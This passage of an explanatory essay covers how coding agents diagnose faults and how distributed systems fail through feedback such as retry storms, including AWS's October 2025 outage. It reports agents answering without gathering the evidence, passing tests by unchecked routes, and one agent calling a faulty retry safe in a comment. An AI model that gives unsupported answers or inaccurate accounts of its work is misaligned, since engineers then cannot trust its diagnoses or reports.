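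The account also calls for caution because Pinto worked at the company, directed the agent and classified the incidents alone. An open-weights model from DeepSeek handled about 79% of the agent's model calls and Claude Opus about 17%, and nobody traced which model made which mistake. The account is still valuable because it follows real incidents through the agent's own transcripts and the history of the code.

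Pinto proposes a read-only way for agents to inspect production databases, a recorder that keeps every deadlock report, and a copy of the system that can replay production traffic. The team already had a simpler aid, a file of explanations it had ruled out, so that agents wouldn't try them again in a new session. A person also had to know enough about concurrency to doubt the agent and ask for the right evidence, and engineers may lose that skill if agents do most of their debugging.

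### When agents have all the evidence

If access is the main obstacle, agents should do well when they can see everything, and on short programs they do. In *Do Coding Agents Still Need a Debugger?*, Daxerer, Glock and colleagues (2026) put 610 single-line faults into 144 short Python programs and asked agents based on three models to find them. The agents had a precise description of what each program should do, but no tests. Just by reading, they located between 98.2% and 99.9% of the faults. When the researchers rewrote the programs to make them confusing, the agents located between 96.7% and 99.9%.

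Telling the agents to use a debugger and run the code removed over 60% of the remaining errors for the two weaker models, but used 15 to 27 times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. When the tools were optional, the agents stepped through confusing programs with a debugger in no more than 6.2% of runs. Otherwise, they ran the program or answered without running it.

These programs were typically 8 to 19 lines long. In larger systems, full access doesn't guarantee a correct diagnosis. Luo, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Tool Design for Agentic RCA*, gave agents the measurements from 375 deliberately caused failures in systems made of 12 to 64 cooperating services. A Qwen model that could only write its own Python analysis named the right service in 85.4% of cases. With ready-made diagnostic tools, it was right in 82.8% of cases and took less than half as long.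 Adding more kinds of tools sometimes made it worse at locating the cause. In some cases, a tool had already recommended the right answer, but the agent dropped it after looking at more data.

Agents can also leave evidence unread. *How Far Can Root Cause Analysis Go on Real-World Telemetry Data?* (2026) studied an agent working on records of real failures from a telecom company, a bank and a market. The agent often skipped some of the files and tended to choose the first anomaly it found as the cause, just as a human engineer in a hurry might.

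In *Cloud-OpsBench*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) checked whether agents had gathered enough evidence for their answers. They caused 754 faults in two test systems, saved what each diagnostic tool would show, and let 11 models investigate the saved copies. The best scores for naming both the faulty component and the kind of fault were 78% on one system and 68% on the other, and the averages were 59% and 49%. In about 30% of all cases, GPT-5, a 2025 model, gave a correct answer without gathering all the evidence for it.

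An engineer who receives such an answer can't tell it from a lucky guess. *DataTrace* (2026) reports the same problem with repairs, citing AgentLens, a study of coding agents. Depending on the model, between 0.5% and 23.2% of the runs that passed their tests had reached a correct patch by a chaotic or unchecked route. Asking the agent to remove the suspected cause and show that the failure stops would be a better safeguard than asking it for a longer explanation.

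### One team's experience

Few teams have described debugging a large system that AI mostly wrote for them. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (Sheng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is one such account. The team's system, FuzzingBrain, searched other people's software for security faults and repaired them. They entered it in a competition run by DARPA, the American defence research agency, where it found 28 faults, including six previously unknown ones, patched 14 and came fourth in the final.

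The FuzzingBrain team wrote more than 90% of its code with help from language models. They say this sped up development but made debugging significantly harder, because they were less familiar with code they hadn't written themselves. This is one team's impression, with no comparison group. The team was also running about 100 virtual machines against a deadline, which would make any system hard to debug.

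The faults were mostly ordinary. A deadlock froze one service after a few hours. The team traced it and replaced the hand-written locks with a standard component that handles sharing safely. Several processes wrote to a file with the same name, so the system sometimes submitted the wrong file. A missing parameter in a function call silently crashed the programs that checked patches, so many patches went out unchecked.

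In the most serious failure, FuzzingBrain did very well for three days of the final and submitted nothing after the fourth day. The team still doesn't know why, because the logs were on temporary machines that disappeared when the competition ended, and familiarity with the code would not have recovered them.

### Regenerating the faulty part

When an agent can rewrite a module in minutes, a team may be tempted to replace a faulty module without finding out why it failed. Engineers already do something similar when they replace a broken component with a standard one, as Sheng and colleagues did with their locks.

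Regenerating the code can work if the team knows which module is at fault, the module has a clear interface, and a test reproduces the failure reliably. Suppose a model makes a particular mistake in three out of ten attempts. With a test that catches the mistake, the team can discard the bad versions and will need about 1.4 attempts on average to get a version without it. Without a test, the new version has a 30% chance of containing the same mistake. Carlini's agents could test a new version of part of their compiler by rebuilding the kernel, so trying again took little effort.

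If the mistake is in the request, as it was when the clinic forgot to mention surnames, the failure will return however often the model regenerates the module. It can also return if the cause lies outside the module. If FuzzingBrain's team had regenerated one of the programs that wrote to the shared file, the others would still have overwritten its work.

A model may also repeat a mistake because nobody has written down the rule it broke. In Pinto's deadlock incident, the agent had just repaired one part of the system where undoing a transaction made the program's loaded data unusable. In the same change, it added a retry to help another part survive deadlocks. The retry undid the transaction between attempts, which the agent described as safe in a comment, and this caused the same error again. Writing "never undo the whole transaction here" in the agent's instructions might have prevented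 that, but somebody first had to understand the error well enough to write it.

Regenerating a module can also lose years of small corrections that no test covers. The new version has no record of running without faults, so the team has to start counting fault-free hours again.

The team can apply Cleve and Zeller's standard without reading either version of the module. They run the old module and see the failure, swap in the new one and see it stop, then put the old one back and see it return. This takes three runs if the failure happens every time, but if it happens once in a thousand runs, the team needs about 3,000 clean runs of the new module, by the 3/n formula, to show that the failure has become rarer.

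The clinic's double bookings have a short explanation: the desk released the lock between checking the slot and booking it. Someone who knows this can search the rest of the program for the same mistake, including in code that hasn't failed yet. If the clinic instead regenerated its booking code until double bookings seemed to stop, it might never learn the cause.

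## Failures that arise from interaction rather than from a faulty part

The clinic's engineers can trace its double bookings to one piece of code that breaks its specification. In some other failures, every part meets its specification but the system as a whole still does something nobody wanted, so there is no faulty part to find.

### What counts as emergent

*Emergent behaviour* is behaviour of a whole system that nobody specified for any of its parts. In the narrow sense, a failure is emergent only if every part meets its own specification. People often use the term more loosely for any surprise, which would include an ordinary fault that nobody has found yet. Once engineers find an ordinary fault, they can stop the failure by repairing the part that breaks its specification.

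In *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems* (2006), the computer scientist Jeffrey Mogul called on researchers to classify such failures and learn to predict them. His examples came from both inside and outside computing. One was London's Millennium Footbridge, which swayed alarmingly when it opened in 2000. Pedestrians adjusted their steps to a slight sway, and this made the sway larger.

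Critics have objected that "emergent" may only mean that nobody did the analysis. In *Emergent Misbehavior*, Rushby asked whether such failures were emergent or just unexpected and answered "probably the latter", though he thought it might still be useful to treat some as a separate kind. Graduate students at Brown University raised a similar objection in Gomez (2009), *11/3 Reviews*. Steve Gomez argued that whoever writes a program generally has a view of the whole system, so failing to predict its behaviour is no different from building a buggy one. James Tavares said his usual reaction to Mogul's examples was "that's a bad design; someone should fix that bug".

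The critics are right that the label explains nothing. Engineers now know how to calculate the effect of pedestrians on a footbridge, so they would call the same sway a design error today. But the category is useful because reviewing, testing or proving each part separately won't reveal these failures. Gomez's argument also works better for a small program than for a large company's systems, where different teams or coding agents change different parts and there may be nobody who sees the whole.

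### How sound parts fail together

A part can depend on an assumption that nobody wrote down. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after launch. Its guidance software came from Ariane 4, where it had worked, and relied on the rocket's horizontal speed staying below a limit. Ariane 5 flew a different path and exceeded that limit.

Parts can also compete for a shared resource. The clinic's backup and its list-printing program might each take a minute when run alone, but if both use the same disk at seven in the morning, the list could still be unprinted when the first patient arrives.

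Feedback between components is often harder to spot, and a component may work correctly until it interacts with the others. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which each component acts to stabilize itself after a shock and, in doing so, destabilizes the others.

The sociologist Charles Perrow gave a more general account in *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. He thought serious accidents were inevitable in systems whose parts interact in ways that operators don't expect and can't easily see, and are also *tightly coupled*, so that trouble in one part spreads to the next before anyone can intervene. Perrow warned that safety devices could make matters worse by adding interactions. Other researchers replied that some organisations run complex, tightly coupled systems,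 such as air traffic control, with few accidents. Both properties are hard to measure, so his theory is more useful for deciding where to look for trouble than for predicting how often it will occur.

### A brief slowdown that never ends

Retrying failed requests usually makes a system more reliable, but it can also keep the system from recovering. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model of this problem, a service can handle 35 requests per step and clients send 30. In the following example, a step is one second, and a client resends its request every four seconds until it gets an answer. The service handles requests in order of arrival, including repeats of requests it has already answered.

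If the service freezes for three seconds, 90 requests pile up. It then clears five more per second than arrive, nobody waits long enough to send a repeat, and the backlog is gone 18 seconds later. A five-second freeze goes very differently:

| Second | New requests | Repeats | Requests handled | Left in the queue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (frozen) | 30 | 0 | 0 | 120 |
| 5 (frozen) | 30 | 30 | 0 | 180 |
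| 6 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 205 |
| 10 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 305 |
| 14 | 30 | 30 | 35 | 405 |

The freeze is over by second 6, but 60 requests now arrive every second and the queue keeps growing. From second 10 the service also wastes time on repeats of requests it has already answered. By second 17, some clients are sending a third copy.

Restarting the service with an empty queue after second 14 would stop the overload only briefly, because the 195 clients still waiting for an answer would all send their requests again within four seconds.

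This is a *metastable failure*, in which feedback keeps a system failing after the original cause has gone. Farahbakhsh and colleagues point out that clients can prevent this one by waiting longer before each successive retry. The researchers prefer to have the service handle first-time requests before repeats, which avoids the extra delay. In the example, 150 first-time requests would be waiting when the freeze ended. That backlog would shrink by five a second and be gone in 30 seconds, however many repeats arrived.

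In *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (2022), Huang, Magnusson and colleagues produced the same effect with a real database. Three copies of MongoDB handled about 6,200 requests a second, and clients retried up to four times, waiting three seconds each time. The database recovered when the researchers took away 78% of the main server's processing power for ten seconds, but when they took away 80%, it didn't recover for the rest of the 500-second run. By then clients were sending about 20,000 requests a second, of which only about 600 succeeded. Ending the slowdown one second earlier, or starting with about 30% less load, prevented the failure.

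So engineers can't easily find the danger point by trying a few typical slowdowns. No load is safe if clients can retry without limit, but there is a safe level if they limit their retries. When retries can multiply the load by at most w, and the service's capacity stays the same, the service will recover from any temporary shock if its normal load is below capacity divided by w. With two retries allowed, w is 3, so the example service would be safe below about 11.7 requests a second.

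Few companies would leave two-thirds of their computers idle to get that guarantee. Huang and colleagues give the example of a database that can handle 300 requests a second. If the operator adds a cache that answers 90% of requests from memory, the service can handle 3,000. If the cache fails at that load, the database suddenly gets ten times as many requests as it can handle. Charapko, who co-wrote the study, argued in the talk *It Is OK to Be Metastable* (2024) that staying out of the vulnerable range is sometimes impossible.

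### How often these failures happen, and how they end

Bronson, Aghayev and colleagues (2021) named this class of failure in *Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems*, using simplified versions of incidents at Facebook. They said the pattern was common but gave no figures. Brooker (2021), an engineer who writes about distributed systems, welcomed the paper but thought it overstated its novelty, because people in control engineering, health care and operations research already knew the problem well.

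Huang and colleagues searched hundreds of public incident reports and found 21 likely cases. They added one from Twitter, making 22 at 11 organisations. At least four of the 15 major outages over about a decade at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, were of this kind. Of the outages with a reported length, about a third lasted four to ten hours, and one lasted more than three days.

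These figures suggest that metastable failures are rare but account for a substantial share of the worst outages. They don't measure what share of all software failures are metastable, because companies publish reports mainly about severe outages and some of the reports were too vague to classify with certainty.

Retries sustained more than half of the metastable failures. Engineers' mistakes, such as a bad configuration, and older undetected faults together accounted for about 45% of the triggers. The engineers often began by undoing the change that triggered the failure, but that can't end a metastable failure by itself, since the feedback continues without the trigger. In more than half of the cases, they turned away some of the load. In other cases, they restarted servers to empty the queues, added capacity or changed the retry rules.

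Engineers who misread such a failure can make the next one more likely. After an outage of Amazon's SimpleDB database in 2014, engineers decided its servers should keep retrying rather than give up, although retries had sustained the overload. Spotify's engineers responded to a retry storm by recording more detail about failed requests. In a later outage, writing those records added work to every retry.

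### Amazon's outage of October 2025

The outage in AWS's Northern Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025 involved both an ordinary race and a metastable failure. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region*, it began with the database DynamoDB. Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the system that translates names into numerical addresses. One automated process, the Planner, regularly writes a new plan listing the addresses to use. Three copies of another process, the Enactor, independently apply the plans, so that updates can continue if one copy fails.

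Each Enactor checked once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the last one applied. One Enactor then ran into unusual delays:

| Step | Delayed Enactor | Second Enactor | DynamoDB's addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Checks that its plan is newer, then gets held up | | Valid |
| 2 | | Applies a much newer plan | Valid |
| 3 | Overwrites it with the old plan | Starts deleting very old plans | Valid, but old |
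| 4 | | Deletes the old plan | None |

As in the clinic's double booking, a program acted on a check that had gone out of date. The empty record also left the system in an inconsistent state that stopped every Enactor from applying another plan, so people had to repair it by hand. They restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., about two and a half hours after the failure began, but disruption continued for nearly twelve more hours.

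Much of the delay came from EC2, which rents out virtual machines. EC2 needs DynamoDB to maintain a lease on each of its physical servers. While DynamoDB was unreachable, leases gradually ran out. When it came back, EC2's lease manager tried to renew them all, but there were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish and went back in the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse". It fits the definition of a metastable failure because the retries kept the system overloaded after the trigger had gone.

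Engineers had no established procedure for this situation and worked cautiously to avoid causing more damage. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting some of the machines that ran the lease manager, which emptied their queues. All the leases were back by 5:28. But the delay had created a backlog in another system that tells new virtual machines how to connect to the network, and that system didn't return to normal until 10:36.

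Meanwhile, a safety mechanism called automatic failover took healthy capacity out of service. AWS's load balancers, which spread traffic across machines, regularly check whether each machine is healthy. Some new machines failed these checks only because their network settings hadn't arrived. The results alternated between failing and passing, which overloaded the checking system and triggered the failover. Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 a.m. Perrow warned about this kind of interaction between safety devices.

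Only part of this outage was emergent by the narrow definition. The race was an ordinary concurrency fault, because the DNS software was supposed to keep a valid address and didn't. The later failures came from interactions between retries, leases and health checks. If a specification had required the lease manager to recover after losing every lease, the collapse would also have counted as an ordinary fault. AWS attributes none of this to AI-written code in its account.

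### Amazon's shop and the missing incident data

Reporters did connect AI with a separate series of failures in Amazon's online shop in early 2026. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports four high-severity incidents in one week. In one outage the same month, customers couldn't check out or see prices. Fortune (2026) says there were more than 22,000 user reports and that Amazon blamed "a software code deployment".

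The Financial Times, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, quoted an internal briefing note for a meeting on 10 March. The note described a "trend of incidents" in recent months, with "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors. It also listed new uses of AI for which "best practices and safeguards are not yet fully established". Ars Technica published a version of the story as *After outages, Amazon to make senior engineers sign off on AI-assisted changes* (2026).

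Amazon disputed much of this. It said that only one of the incidents reviewed involved AI tools, that none involved AI-written code, and that it had not introduced new approval requirements for engineers working with AI. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon blamed user error and systems that let the error spread further than it should have. It added that the Financial Times had corrected some of its initial claims.

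The accounts conflict less than they first appear to. Amazon's denial covers a few outages in one week, while Retail Gazette's *Amazon reviews AI processes after website outages disrupt shoppers* says the internal documents described a pattern going back to the third quarter. An "AI-assisted change" can also mean one that a person made on an AI tool's advice, without any AI-written code. Amazon has a commercial interest in defending AI tools, and the newspaper's quotations come from a note that the public can't read in full. Without a detailed report on each incident, these outages are weak evidence for or against machine-written code. By Amazon's account, though, one outage combined an outdated document, an AI tool, an engineer who followed its advice and systems that let the error spread.

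Broader evidence is scarce. In 2025 DORA, a research group at Google that studies software delivery, surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals. Teams that used AI more tended to deliver software faster but less stably, which by DORA's measures means that more releases needed urgent repair. Google sells AI coding tools, so it had no obvious reason to want the finding about instability. But the answers were self-reported, and the survey can't show that AI caused the instability.

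To measure the effect properly, researchers would need incident records that identify the change responsible for each failure and who or what wrote it. They would also need to know what share of all changes were machine-written. If AI wrote 80% of a company's changes and those changes caused 70% of its outages, that would not show that AI-written changes cause outages more often than human-written ones.

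### Defences that don't need a full explanation

Operators can limit the damage from a failure without understanding its cause, though each method has gaps:

| Defence | What it usually catches | What gets through |
|---|---|---|
| *Staged release*: give a new version to a few users first | Frequent errors in the new version | Rare errors, and overload that appears only at full scale |
| *Automatic rollback*: restore the old version when errors rise | Failures that stop when the change goes away | Feedback that has outlasted the change, and damaged data |
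| *Load limits*: turn away excess requests and cap retries | Overload, whatever started it | Wrong answers at normal load |
| *Isolation*: run separate copies for separate groups of users | Failures confined to one copy | Failures in anything the copies share, or in code they all run |
| *Fault injection*: break things deliberately | Poor recovery from the faults engineers try | Combinations nobody tries |
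| *Monitoring*: measure errors, delays and load | Changes in whatever engineers measure | Wrong output that looks normal |

A staged release can pass even when the full release would be disastrous. Suppose a database runs at 60% of its capacity and a new version of the clinic's software doubles the work each request creates. With 1% of users on the new version, the load rises to 60.6%, which nobody would notice. With everyone on it, the load would reach 120%. Something similar may have happened at Microsoft's Azure cloud in July 2021. Huang and colleagues report that a faulty version, which used more processing power than the old one, went out just before a long holiday weekend. The light holiday traffic may have hidden the problem, and the system became overloaded when normal traffic returned.

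Rollback is most useful in the short period before feedback can sustain the failure. In the retry example, operators who end the freeze within three seconds need to do nothing else. After that, they also need a load limit, and they may have to turn away far more users than they expect. Once the queue reaches 405 requests, a new request waits more than eleven seconds, long enough for its client to send three copies. Even if operators turned away half of the new users, the service would still receive 45 requests a second and could handle only 35.

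Isolation worked only partly in AWS's October outage. Customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB tables in other regions could still use those copies. But customers of Redshift, an AWS database for analysis, briefly couldn't use some login credentials in any region, because Redshift relied on a service in Northern Virginia. AWS's support website switched to another region as planned, but then locked out legitimate users. Its designers had prepared for the account-checking system to stop responding, but it returned invalid data instead.

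Fault injection can reveal feedback loops while engineers are watching. Twitter regularly tested its services under unusually heavy loads, and one such test put a core service into a metastable failure. Long queues used up memory, so the program spent more time reclaiming it, which slowed its work and made the queues longer. Returning the load to its pre-test level didn't restore the service, so engineers had to restart it. The failure set off internal alarms but wasn't close to causing a public outage.

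Engineers can also look for such feedback in a model before they risk a live system. *Analyzing Metastable Failures* (Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues, 2025) combines queueing mathematics, simulation and imitation services to predict when a service becomes vulnerable. The model can only include interactions its builders know about. After the October outage, AWS planned to test the lease manager's recovery, limit how much capacity failed health checks could remove, and add a throttle that responds to queue length.

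### What faster release does to them

Coding agents let teams release more often. When each release is small, engineers can identify and reverse a bad change more easily, but frequent releases leave less time to observe each version.

Suppose a service receives a million requests a day and sends 1% of them to the new version. In three days, that version handles 30,000 requests, and if none fails, the 3/n formula rules out failure rates above one in 10,000. If the team releases ten times a day and each trial ends when the next begins, each version handles only 1,000 requests. A trial with no failures then rules out only failure rates above three in 1,000, a limit 30 times higher.

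The team could run several trials at once, but then the changes may interact. Four changes make six pairs, while forty make 780. Trials on separate groups of users won't reveal changes that fail only in combination. If all forty reach the same users, the errors may show up, but an automatic rollback may not be able to identify which changes to remove.

Load limits and isolation are more reliable because they don't depend on how long anyone has watched a version. They work only if agents can't change them in an ordinary release, so even a one-line change to the retry rules or to what the copies share should get a slower release and a human reviewer.
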